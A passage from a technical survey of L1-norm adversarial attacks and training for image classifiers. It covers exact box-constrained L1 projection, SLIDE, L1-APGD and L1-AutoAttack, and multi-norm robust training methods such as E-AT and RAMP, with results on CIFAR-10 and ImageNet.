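The values compete for the same budget. Putting a price λ on each unit of budget separates them, because each $a_i$ then only has to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(m_i - a_i)^2 + \lambda a_i$. That minimum is at $m_i - \lambda$, or at the nearer end of the allowed range if $m_i - \lambda$ falls outside it:

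$$a_i = \max\big(0,\ \min(m_i - \lambda,\ \gamma_i)\big)$$

If the proposed changes, each capped at its room, add up to ε or less, then λ = 0. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the $a_i$ add up to exactly ε.

The plain L1 projection has the same form without $\gamma_i$. It sets its threshold as if every value could move as far as the step proposes, so it subtracts too much from the values that can move that far.

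Take an image with three values, x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), a budget of 1 and a proposed change of (1.0, 0.45, 0.7).

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room to go up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Proposed change | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 2.15 |
| After the L1 projection | 0.617 | 0.067 | 0.317 | 1.00 |
| After clipping as well | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.317 | 0.48 |
| Exact projection | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.575 | 1.00 |

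The L1 projection subtracts 0.383 from every change. This assigns 0.617 of the budget to the first value, which can change by at most 0.1, so clipping discards the other 0.517. The exact projection subtracts λ = 0.125. The first value still changes by its limit of 0.1 and the other two share the remaining 0.9, so the changes use the whole budget.

Clipping first and then projecting isn't exact either. In the example it produces (0.017, 0.367, 0.617), which uses the whole budget but needlessly pulls the first value back from its limit. The exact projection is a straight-line distance of 0.917 from the proposed point, compared with 0.990 for clipping first and 1.051 for clipping last. Under L0, clipping first is exact because a limit on the number of changed pixels doesn't depend on how far each one moves. PGD0 uses that order.

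To find λ, Croce and Hein give an algorithm that amounts to this:

1. Cap each proposed change at its room and add up the results. If the total is at most ε, stop, because λ is 0.
2. List the prices at which some value changes its behaviour. Value $i$ comes away from its limit at λ = $m_i - \gamma_i$ and reaches zero at λ = $m_i$, so a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 such prices.
3. Sort the list and raise λ through it from 0. Between two neighbouring prices the total falls in a straight line, and its slope is the number of values that are neither at their limit nor at zero.
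4. Stop at the interval in which the total reaches ε, and solve for λ there.

In the example, the capped changes add up to 1.25. As λ increases from 0, the second and third values start shrinking immediately, while the first stays at its limit until λ reaches 0.9. The total therefore has to fall by 0.25 at a rate of 2 per unit of λ, so λ is 0.125.

Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time for $d$ values grows as $d \log d$, the same as for the plain L1 projection. Wang and colleagues had already derived the form of the solution in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), but they gave no algorithm for computing it. Croce and Hein learned of this work after their own paper was accepted. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat use a simpler method in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026). The total never increases as λ rises, so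 they find λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

### The budget that clipping throws away

Croce and Hein proved that the clipped perturbation never has a larger L1 size than the exact one. When a proposal exceeds the budget, the L1 projection brings it back to a size of exactly ε. Clipping then reduces that size by the amount it removes, and the procedure does not reassign the lost budget to other values. The exact projection can also end below ε, but only when the proposed directions have too little room to absorb the budget.

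Croce and Hein simulated attack steps on random images to measure how large the loss is. Each trial started from a random perturbation inside S, added a step of length 12 spread equally over $k$ values, and measured the L1 size after each kind of projection. The exact projection stayed at the edge of the L1 ball for every $k$, but the clipped perturbation was far inside the ball when the step changed fewer than about 50 values. Croce and Hein conclude that SLIDE, which changes 31 values per step, cannot easily reach large parts of the allowed set.

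That conclusion is probably too strong for SLIDE itself. At this budget its step length is 3.06, about a quarter of the length in the simulation, so it overshoots the box by much less. Measurements on real networks fit this reading. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE, the attack of Maini and colleagues, and their own new attack on two robust CIFAR-10 models, each with both kinds of projection. The exact projection helped in almost every case, but it improved the two older attacks only slightly. It improved the new attack, which takes much longer steps, considerably more.

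An attack can become much weaker if it ignores a limit until the end. In a later experiment, Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single value, which amounts to shrinking every $\gamma_i$. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, either projecting onto all the limits at every step or ignoring the cap and clipping the finished perturbation. Croce and Hein's attack fooled the network on 92.2% of correctly classified images when it projected throughout, and on 46.7% when the perturbation was clipped at the end. For FMN, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. SLIDE faces a milder version of this problem, because the pixel range is a much looser limit than the cap and SLIDE clips after every step, so it can use some of the lost budget later.

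### The steepest step inside the box

The box also changes the best direction. Each unit of budget used on value $i$ raises the loss by about $|w_i|$, where $w$ is the gradient, so without the box the steepest step uses the whole budget on the value with the largest $|w_i|$. With the box, that value can change only until it reaches the end of its range. The remaining budget should then go to the value with the next-largest $|w_i|$ until that one reaches its limit, and so on until the budget runs out.

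Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ list the values from the largest $|w_i|$ to the smallest, and let $\gamma_i$ now be the room in the direction of the gradient's sign. If $k$ is the first position at which the rooms add up to at least ε, the steepest step is

$$\delta_{\pi_i} = \begin{cases} \gamma_{\pi_i}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{\pi_i}) & i < k \\ \big(\varepsilon - \sum_{j<k} \gamma_{\pi_j}\big)\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{\pi_k}) & i = k \\ 0 & i > k \end{cases}$$

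For the image x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) with gradient (3, 2, 1) and a budget of 1, the steepest step that stays in the pixel range is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The first two values rise to their maximum of 1, and the third gets the remaining 0.4 of the budget, although it has room for 0.8. This step raises the loss by about 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.7. The steepest step of the plain L1 ball is (1, 0, 0), which would raise the loss by about 3, but clipping cuts it to (0.1, 0, 0) and the rise to about 0.3.

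How many values the step changes depends on how much room the high-gradient values have. Croce and Hein calculated the average for images whose values are uniformly random between 0 and 1. The room is then also uniformly random, whichever way the gradient points, and the question becomes how many random numbers between 0 and 1 it takes to reach a total of 12:

$$\mathbb{E}[k] = \sum_{m=0}^{d-1} P\big(U_1 + \dots + U_m < \varepsilon\big)$$

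where the $U_j$ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. At ε = 12 the answer is about 24.67. A rough calculation gives the same figure. Each value absorbs half a unit on average, and the last one needed has on average a third of a unit of room to spare, so the count is close to 2 × (12 + 1/3). Croce and Hein also proved a lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5 at this budget. Under the usual L1 budget, the steepest step changes dozens of values even though the norm itself favours changing one.

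### Was SLIDE right to change 31 values?

Tramèr and Boneh chose dense steps because steps that change a single value made slow progress. The pixel range gives a better justification, since the 31 values they change are reasonably close to the average of 24.7 and far from 1. The attack of Maini and colleagues changes 5 to 20 values per step, a little below the average.

The match is looser than it looks, because 24.7 describes one step that uses the whole budget, while SLIDE's steps have length 3.06. By the same arithmetic, a steepest step of that length from a clean image would change about seven values. SLIDE also changes each of its 31 values by about 0.1, whereas the steepest step moves each value it changes to its limit.

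The number of values needed also varies widely around the average. If the high-gradient values are black and the gradient points towards white, each can change by a full unit, so 12 values are enough. If each can change by only 0.1 before reaching the limit of the pixel range, the step needs 120.

Croce and Hein tested the choice by running SLIDE for 100 steps at five densities against twelve CIFAR-10 models. The table gives the accuracy of four of these models on 1,000 test images attacked at ε = 12. Lower numbers mean a better attack.

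| Attacks the model trained on | 3 values | 9 values | 31 values | 92 values | 307 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (Engstrom and colleagues) | 34.0% | 23.6% | **14.2%** | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| L2 (Rice, Wong and Kolter) | 47.0% | 37.6% | **32.3%** | 45.2% | 65.2% |
| L∞, L2 and L1, averaged (Maini and colleagues) | 71.7% | 64.4% | 53.8% | **51.8%** | 64.7% |
| L1 (Croce and Hein) | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | **64.4%** | 65.7% |

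Changing 31 values, the default, worked best on eight of the twelve models. Changing 92 values worked best on three, which had all been trained on L1 attacks, alone or in a mixture, and changing 3 values worked best on one. The default density is therefore a good guess for most networks, but it is too sparse for several of those trained on L1 attacks.

### L1-APGD

No single density suits every image and network, and an attack that changes only about 25 values per step makes slow progress in 10 or 100 steps. Croce and Hein therefore start the attack with a high density and lower it as the perturbation develops. They called the result L1-APGD, after Auto-PGD (APGD), the self-adjusting version of PGD they had built for L∞ and L2 in 2020.

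L1-APGD does not take the box-aware steepest step. It keeps SLIDE's simpler kind of step, in which the $t$ values with the largest gradients all move equally far, and leaves the box to the exact projection. What it borrows from the theory is the idea that $t$ should depend on the image and on the progress of the attack. On CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

1. Set $t$ to a fifth of all values, which is 614, and the step length η to the full budget of 12. The first step moves each of the 614 values by about 0.02, or 5/255.
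2. Compute the gradient, move the $t$ values with the largest entries by η/$t$ each in the direction of the gradient's sign, and apply the exact projection.
3. If the loss is the highest so far, store this image as the best one.
4. After every 4% of the planned steps, rounded up, choose a new $t$ and a new η.
5. At the end, return the best image found, which need not be the last.

The new $t$ depends on how many values the best perturbation so far has changed:

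$$t_{\text{new}} = \frac{\text{number of values changed in the best perturbation}}{1.5}$$

Each step thus changes fewer values than the perturbation already does, which lowers $t$ quickly at first. If the best perturbation still has all 614 of its original changes at the first check, $t$ drops to 409. The projection also lowers $t$, because subtracting λ from the size of every change removes the small ones. The attack then refines the remaining changes.

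The step length then follows from $t$:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \max(\eta / 1.5,\ \varepsilon/10) & \text{if } t_{\text{new}} \ge 0.95\, t_{\text{old}} \\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When $t$ has stopped falling, the perturbation has probably settled on roughly the right values and long steps overshoot, so the attack shortens its steps, to a minimum of 1.2. When $t$ has fallen by more than 5%, the sparser steps can reach images that the denser ones could not, so the attack resets the step length to 12 and restarts from the best image it has stored.

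Suppose $t$ is 200, so each step changes 200 values. If the best perturbation contains 290 changed values at the next check, the new $t$ is 193, which is 97% of the old one, and a step length of 12 shrinks to 8. If it contains 240, the new $t$ is 160, and the attack goes back to its best image with a step length of 12.

With the exact projection, long steps also help keep values at their limits. If a value already at its limit still has one of the largest gradients, the next step pushes it past the limit again. The projection then subtracts only from the overshoot, so the value ends up back at its limit. SLIDE leaves values already at their limits out of the step, so the next projection reduces them along with everything else.

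L1-APGD ends up close to the theoretical density, although nothing forces it to. By the last iterations its steps change about 2ε values on average, or roughly 24, though the number varies between models. Its schedule scales with the number of steps, so a 100-step attack adjusts the density every four steps and a 10-step attack after every step. For the short attacks used in training, Croce and Hein started with a twentieth of all values instead of a fifth.

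### Starting from a larger ball

The images with the highest loss probably lie on the edges and corners of S, where few values have changed and the perturbation uses the full L1 budget. A gradient method needs many steps to reach these edges and corners. The same images lie well inside any larger L1 ball, where an attack can move freely around them.

The multi-ε version of L1-APGD uses this in three phases. With 100 steps and a budget of 12, it takes 30 steps in a ball of radius 36, 30 in a ball of radius 24 and 40 in the true ball of radius 12, always staying inside the pixel range. Each later phase starts from the previous result, projected onto the smaller set. Only the last 40 steps produce perturbations within the original budget, but they start from a good region, and Croce and Hein found that a few of them were enough to overtake attacks that had spent all 100 steps inside the true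 ball.

### How strong the attack is

Croce and Hein ran each gradient attack for 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 12. They also ran their L1 version of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries to the network.

| Model | Unaltered images | SLIDE | Brendel–Bethge | L1-APGD (multi-ε) | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three norms, averaged (Maini and colleagues) | 84.6% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 50.4% | 68.4% |
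| Multi steepest descent (Maini and colleagues) | 82.1% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 63.5% |
| L2 (Rice, Wong and Kolter) | 89.1% | 32.3% | 35.2% | 27.1% | 50.3% |
| L∞ (Engstrom and colleagues) | 88.7% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 28.0% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng) | 79.4% | 33.3% | 72.6% | 41.4% | 20.2% |

L1-APGD left the lowest accuracy on eleven of the twelve models in the full comparison. It took 27 seconds to attack 1,000 images on a ResNet-18, compared with 25 for SLIDE and 149 for Brendel–Bethge. Even the single-ε version with 25 steps beat SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues with 100 steps.

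The exception is Xiao and colleagues' network, whose unusual activation function makes its gradients unreliable for attacks without making the network robust. Square Attack fooled it far more often than any gradient attack did. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. Clipping each proposed change to the pixel range, as the original L∞ and L2 versions do, worked badly for L1. Croce and Hein got much better results by tripling the size of each proposed change and then projecting it exactly onto S, which also makes the perturbation sparser.

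They combined these attacks into L1-AutoAttack, a fixed set of four that needs no tuning:

- L1-APGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with five runs of 100 steps;
- L1-APGD with the same number of steps on a second loss, which targets particular wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, with nine restarts;
- the L1 Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

As a check, they compared L1-AutoAttack with the combined result of five other attacks that used more than twice the computation. On each of the twelve models, accuracy under L1-AutoAttack was at most 0.7 points higher than under the five attacks combined, and often it was lower.

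Several models did worse in the retests than in their published results. The average-trained model of Maini and colleagues dropped from the 54.0% they had reported to 46.8%, and their multi-steepest-descent model dropped from 53.0% to 46.5%. A model by Xu and Yang dropped from a published L1 accuracy of 59.6% to 7.6%. The L1-only model of Maini and colleagues had 7.9% in their own tests, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports 0.00% for it under APGD with a margin loss and 0.01% under an unrelated general-purpose solver.

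### What L1-APGD still misses

The experiments of Shirian and colleagues show that L1-APGD, though a strong attack, can fall short of optimal. Capping how much each value can change shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, so a perfect attack could never do better with the cap than without it. On an undefended ImageNet vision transformer with an L1 budget of 20, a single 100-step run of L1-APGD fooled the network on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that succeeded under the cap was also available to the uncapped attack, which therefore missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the images.

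More runs shrink the gap. On a ResNet-50, with a looser cap of 64/255, the capped attack led by 4.0 points after one run (92.7% against 88.7%) and by 2.0 after five (94.4% against 92.4%). L1-AutoAttack uses restarts for this reason, but training loops usually run the attack only once.

The same experiments show that L1 attacks need concentrated changes far less often than one would think from the geometry. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended network, attacks with a cap of 32/255 or tighter kept at least 95% of their original success rate. Results varied more on robust networks. A cap of 32/255 was enough for L1-APGD on Croce and Hein's L1-trained model at a budget of 4, but the attack needed uncapped changes on a transformer trained against L∞ attacks, as expected of a network that has learned to ignore small changes everywhere.

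L1-APGD also does not always find the sparsest solution. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared it at p = 1.01 with a Frank–Wolfe attack, which moves towards corners of the allowed set instead of projecting. L1-APGD changed more values than the Frank–Wolfe attack on most models. Both attacks produced denser perturbations on adversarially trained networks, in line with SLIDE's better results at 92 values on L1-trained networks. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) points to a separate weakness in SLIDE and L1-APGD, which converge slowly because their steps move only the top $k$ values.

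## 2021 onward: multi-step L1 training that stays robust

Croce and Hein built L1-APGD to test defences, but adversarial training also needs a strong attack, so in *Mind the Box* they used a 10-step version of it for training. The resulting network, trained only on L1 attacks, resisted new ones at a budget of 12, where the L1-only models of Maini and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues had failed.

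### A collapse with ten attack steps

Croce and Hein first trained a CIFAR-10 network for 30 epochs against ten-step SLIDE at its default density, where each step changes the 1% of colour values with the largest gradients. During training they measured accuracy under the same attack and under 100-step L1-APGD. The network resisted both at first. Around iteration 4,000, about a third of the way through if the batches held the usual 128 images, accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero on both training and test images, while accuracy under SLIDE stayed high.

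This is catastrophic overfitting, and it happened with ten attack steps instead of one. It probably also explains the L1 models from 2019 and 2020 that resisted only the attack they were trained on.

Raising SLIDE's density from 1% (31 values per step) to 5% (154 values) prevented the collapse, but the network reached only about 50% robust accuracy. Training with 10-step L1-APGD also prevented the collapse and gave a more robust network. For the final model, Croce and Hein trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, using a smooth activation function (softplus) instead of the usual ReLU. It correctly classified 87.1% of 1,000 unaltered test images, and 60.3% of them under L1-AutoAttack at ε = 12.

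Five older attacks that had no part in the training together reduced accuracy to 59.7%, only 0.6 points lower than L1-AutoAttack did. Most of them were run with several restarts or many iterations. The pointwise attack, which had broken the L1 model of Maini and colleagues, reduced accuracy only to 79.7%. The 0.6-point gap may mean that the network adapted slightly to L1-APGD, but the corresponding gap in the L1 models of Liu and colleagues was about 48 points. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error on all these figures is about three points either way.

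### Is fixed sparsity the cause?

Croce and Hein hypothesize that because SLIDE produces perturbations of nearly the same sparsity every time, training never covers the rest of the allowed set, and the network becomes robust only to the kind of perturbations it was trained on. L1-APGD varies the sparsity of its perturbations as it runs, so the network trains on a wider range of them.

Unless a step reverses an earlier change, a SLIDE perturbation always has at least about 31 changed values. Once a perturbation uses the whole budget, the next step adds another 3.06 units, about 0.1 to each of 31 values, and the projection removes the excess by reducing every change by the same amount. If the perturbation also changes values outside those 31, that amount is less than 0.1, so all 31 stay changed. If it changes no others, it consists of exactly those 31. Training therefore never includes perturbations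 that push only a dozen or two dozen values all the way to black or white, which include many of the corners of the allowed set. L1-APGD can reach them because its steps become sparser.

But the same arithmetic also counts against the hypothesis. At 5% density, SLIDE can't produce a perturbation with fewer than about 154 changed values, so it misses even more of the sparse corners. Its density is just as fixed, yet it did not collapse. Fixed sparsity is therefore not enough to cause the failure, and the failed run of Maini and colleagues with random densities had already shown that varying the sparsity is not enough to prevent it.

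SLIDE's limited perturbations also cannot explain the timing on their own. Before iteration 4,000, training on SLIDE did give robustness against L1-APGD, although its perturbations were just as limited then. Something in the network must change at that point. In the L∞ case, the loss surface stops being locally linear, but Croce and Hein did not measure this for L1.

Density fits the results better. Among runs with known densities, those that failed changed at most 31 values per step. Those that succeeded changed 154, started at 154 (the training version of L1-APGD), or drew a number between 15 and 614 (Tramèr and Boneh, at a smaller budget). The comparison between SLIDE at 1% and at 5% is the clearest evidence, because only the density changed. L1-APGD differs from SLIDE in its density, its exact projection, its much longer steps and its returning to the best image so far, so its success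 doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Croce and Hein left that question to future work. They did not run L1-APGD with the density held at 1%, or SLIDE with the exact projection, either of which would have helped to separate the effects.

A later experiment supports a looser version of their idea. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained networks on all three norms with the "average" scheme of Tramèr and Boneh. For the L1 part they used ten steps of SLIDE with its standard settings, although training with this kind of attack alone had collapsed. The network kept 52.1% accuracy under L1 attacks, and a larger one kept 55.0%. They evaluated the larger network at the end of training, so its result does not depend on picking a checkpoint from before a collapse. As in the mixed training of 2019, the L2 and L∞ examples seem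 to have prevented the shortcut.

Shirian and colleagues give a reason why such a shortcut would be dangerous. Their capped attacks on undefended networks succeeded almost as often as uncapped ones, though the capped perturbations were typically spread over nearly three times as many values. Successful L1 perturbations can therefore be concentrated or spread out, and a network that resists one kind may remain vulnerable to the other. However, these networks were already trained, so the experiment does not test what happens during training.

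Croce and Hein attribute the 50% result at 5% density to a weaker training attack. That is plausible for a ten-step attack, but in their 100-step tests, SLIDE was stronger against the L1-trained network when its steps were denser.

### Earlier models under L1-AutoAttack

L1-AutoAttack has fixed settings, so it can compare models from different groups on the same scale. The table includes a model by Madaan, Shin and Hwang, who attack each batch in one randomly chosen norm. It also includes two models trained with images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set. Augustin, Meinke and Hein trained one against L2 attacks, and Carmon and colleagues trained the other against L∞ attacks.

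| Training attacks | Unaltered images | L1, ε = 8 | L1, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Croce and Hein) | 87.1% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| All three norms (Madaan and colleagues) | 82.0% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| All three, average (Maini and colleagues) | 84.6% | 60.3% | 46.8% |
| All three, multi steepest descent (Maini and colleagues) | 82.1% | 58.2% | 46.5% |
| L2, extra data (Augustin and colleagues) | 91.1% | 50.7% | 31.0% |
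| L2 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 91.5% | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| L2 (Rice, Wong and Kolter) | 89.1% | 42.9% | 24.0% |
| L∞, extra data (Carmon and colleagues) | 90.3% | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| L∞ (Engstrom and colleagues) | 88.7% | 16.0% | 4.9% |

Madaan and colleagues had reported 55.0% for their model, so it dropped by three points, compared with about seven for the two models of Maini and colleagues. The ranking changed little. The older papers were wrong mainly about the size of the gap between an L1-trained network and the rest, since no sound L1-trained network existed to compare with.

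L2 training gives limited L1 robustness, and L2-trained models lose more accuracy as the L1 budget grows. Raising the budget from 8 to 12 lowers their accuracy by 17 to 20 points, compared with 10 for the L1-trained model. L∞ training gives almost no L1 robustness at the usual budget. The pattern holds on other datasets. On ImageNet at an L1 budget of 60, Croce and Hein measured 40.5% robust accuracy for an L2-trained ResNet-50 and 4.4% for an L∞-trained one. *Auto-ART* (2026) found the same weakness across ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. On average, their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below their L∞ accuracy, and the L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1.

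### Two norms instead of three

A network trained only against L1 attacks is also weak against other norms. For example, the training recipe above gives about 22% accuracy under L∞ attacks. The 2019 schemes for training against L1, L2 and L∞ together take two to three times as much computation as training against one norm. Croce and Hein's second paper reduced this by dropping the L2 attack.

Their argument is exact for a linear classifier. Let $w$ be its weights and $m$ the lead of the correct class over the other one. An L1 attack can reduce the lead by at most $\varepsilon_1 \max_i |w_i|$ and an L∞ attack by at most $\varepsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i|$. If both attacks fail, then

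$$\max_i |w_i| < \frac{m}{\varepsilon_1}, \qquad \sum_i |w_i| < \frac{m}{\varepsilon_\infty}$$

and therefore

$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \ \le\ \max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |w_i| \ <\ \frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty}$$

An L2 attack of size $r$ reduces the lead by at most $r \lVert w \rVert_2$, so it fails whenever $r$ is no larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty}$. With $\varepsilon_1 = 12$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 8/255$, this threshold is 0.61, which exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A general classifier that is correct everywhere in the L1 and L∞ sets is only guaranteed to resist L2 perturbations up to 0.22.

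Neural networks behave more like the linear case. When Croce and Hein trained with the "max" scheme, the L2 attack almost never produced the highest loss. Their own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), runs either an L1 or an L∞ attack on each batch, choosing each with a probability proportional to the network's current error rate under that attack. It reached 66.4% L2 accuracy without training on L2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for L2 training.

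The following results are averages over three runs of a PreAct ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs. The column for all three norms counts only images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Training attacks | Unaltered images | L1 | All three norms | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 s |
| L2 | 88.9% | 25.3% | 20.9% | 153 s |
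| L1 (10-step L1-APGD) | 85.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | 195 s |
| All three, average | 84.6% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 s |
| All three, max | 80.4% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 s |
| All three, multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 s |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 s |

The L1 row reproduces the 2021 result to within a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, so the original result was not due to a lucky run. E-AT scores about 1.5 points lower than the best schemes but takes a third to half as long to train. In the multi-norm rows, L∞ accuracy limits overall robustness, which is lowest for the schemes most robust to L1 attacks.

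### Fine-tuning robust networks

Training a large network against several norms from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Croce and Hein tested whether a network already robust to one norm could quickly learn to resist the others. Three epochs of E-AT raised an L∞-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 48.7% accuracy against L1 attacks, and from 7.7% to 42.2% against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks combined. Three epochs starting from an undefended network reached only 29.8% against the three combined and reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%. The short run works because the robust network has already learned most of what it needs, despite its low initial L1 accuracy.

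On ImageNet, fine-tuning with E-AT lasted a single epoch, with budgets of 255 for L1, 2 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞. The accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer previously trained against L∞ attacks, rose from 2.7% to 28.4% under L1 attacks and reached 26.7% against all three norms. An epoch of E-AT took around 13.5 hours, compared with 20 for pure L1 training, because L1 attacks needed 15 steps on these larger images and attacks in the other norms needed five.

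Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, worked on what fine-tuning destroys. After one epoch of L1 fine-tuning, an L∞-trained network has lost much of its L∞ robustness. Their method attacks every image in both norms and trains on the worse of the two results, as the max scheme does. It adds a penalty that pulls the network's prediction under the L1 attack towards its prediction under the L∞ attack:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + \frac{\lambda}{n_c} \sum_{i \in C} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty^{(i)} \,\|\, p_1^{(i)}\big)$$

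Here $C$ is the set of $n_c$ images that the network still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack, $p_\infty^{(i)}$ and $p_1^{(i)}$ are its class probabilities for image $i$ under the two attacks, and KL measures how far apart they are. RAMP leaves out the other images because copying the network's wrong predictions on them would teach it those mistakes. When training from scratch, RAMP also runs an ordinary training epoch alongside each adversarial epoch and, layer by layer, keeps the part of the ordinary update that points in a similar direction to the adversarial update.

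| Network | Method | Unaltered images | L1 | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | E-AT | 89.6% | 58.0% | 51.6% |
| | RAMP | 90.6% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet, fine-tuned | E-AT | 68.4% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| | RAMP | 66.0% | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, from scratch | E-AT | 82.2% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| | RAMP | 81.2% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain comes from L∞ robustness, and L1 accuracy stays the same or falls. On ImageNet, where L1 is the hardest of the three norms, RAMP raises L1 accuracy by six points. Part of that lead may come from a weak baseline, since Croce and Hein had measured 26.7% on all three norms for the same network and method. The from-scratch result is less convincing because the max scheme reached 44.0%, and both figures have a standard deviation of more than half a point.

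Multi-norm training still runs into robust overfitting, a slow decline in robust accuracy late in training. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, drawing either an L∞ or an L1 attack for each batch. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, accuracy on all three norms fell from 40.4% at the best checkpoint to 35.1% at the last. With Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of each weight update in different directions, it fell less, from 39.3% to 37.8%.

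*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) builds several specialist networks from a curve that connects trained networks in weight space, and a router chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy on all three norms to 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for multi steepest descent, and L1 accuracy reached 28.4%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on all three norms reached 39.7%. The method switches parts of the network according to the input, as does gated batch normalisation, whose scores were probably too high, so it needs testing with attacks that do not depend on gradients.

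### The best L1 accuracy and what it rests on

The highest L1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 still appears to come from Croce and Hein's second paper. They took a WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks with extra images and fine-tuned it for three epochs on L1 attacks. Its L1 accuracy at ε = 12 rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, ten points above the ResNet-18 of *Mind the Box*. Its clean accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.4%, but its L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. They tested L1 accuracy with only the two L1-APGD attacks from L1-AutoAttack, but on the ResNet-18 these gave the same result as the full set.

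The two models differ in network size, the use of extra data and L∞ pre-training. No experiment varies these one at a time for L1 fine-tuning, but other results give a rough idea of their importance. Network size alone seems to help little, since a WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch on L1 attacks reached 61.6%, only two points more than the ResNet-18. The WideResNet also used a different loss and a shorter schedule, and took almost five times as long per epoch.

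Extra training data probably helps more than a larger network. Croce and Hein used E-AT to fine-tune several networks from Gowal and colleagues. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional images reached 56.9% L1 accuracy, while a larger WideResNet-34-20 trained without them reached 51.2%. With the extra data, a WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights as the 28-10, scored only 1.4 points higher than the 28-10.

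The kind of pre-training matters little as long as the network is already robust. Croce and Hein repeated the L1 fine-tuning on an L2-trained WideResNet-70-16 from the same group. Its L1 accuracy started at 34.6%, more than four times that of the L∞-trained network, and rose to 68.9%. The L∞-trained network finished at 70.2%, but the two results are hard to tell apart on a small test sample.

On ImageNet at an L1 budget of 255, one epoch of L1 fine-tuning gave:

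| Starting network | Unaltered images | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S, L∞-trained | 65.8% | 33.9% |
| DeiT-S, L∞-trained | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.8% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 57.7% | 27.4% |

The two transformers did better than the ResNet-50s, but they also started out more robust in the L2 and L∞ norms. Their lead is therefore weak evidence that transformers are better suited to L1 training.

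Fine-tuning is weak evidence about stability because three epochs with extra data come to about 2,300 weight updates, and the SLIDE run had not yet collapsed at that point. The evidence that L1-APGD training stays robust comes from full-length runs, including 100 epochs of L1-only training on a PreAct ResNet-18 by Yan and colleagues. Their L1 accuracy was 53.1% at the checkpoint they selected and 53.2% at the end, about six points below Croce and Hein's results for the same network and number of attack steps. The two recipes differ in learning rates and schedule. The optimiser also matters, since AdamW reached only 49.7%. Training details can evidently change L1 accuracy by as much as several years of new methods have.

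The 70.2% L1 record used a small amount of data by current standards. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with up to 50 million synthetic images, a hundred times the number of extra images behind that record, and found that adding more still helps. Fine-tuning a network from this line of work on L1 attacks would take much less compute than training it did, and would quite likely raise the record.

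### Robustness to attacks outside the training set

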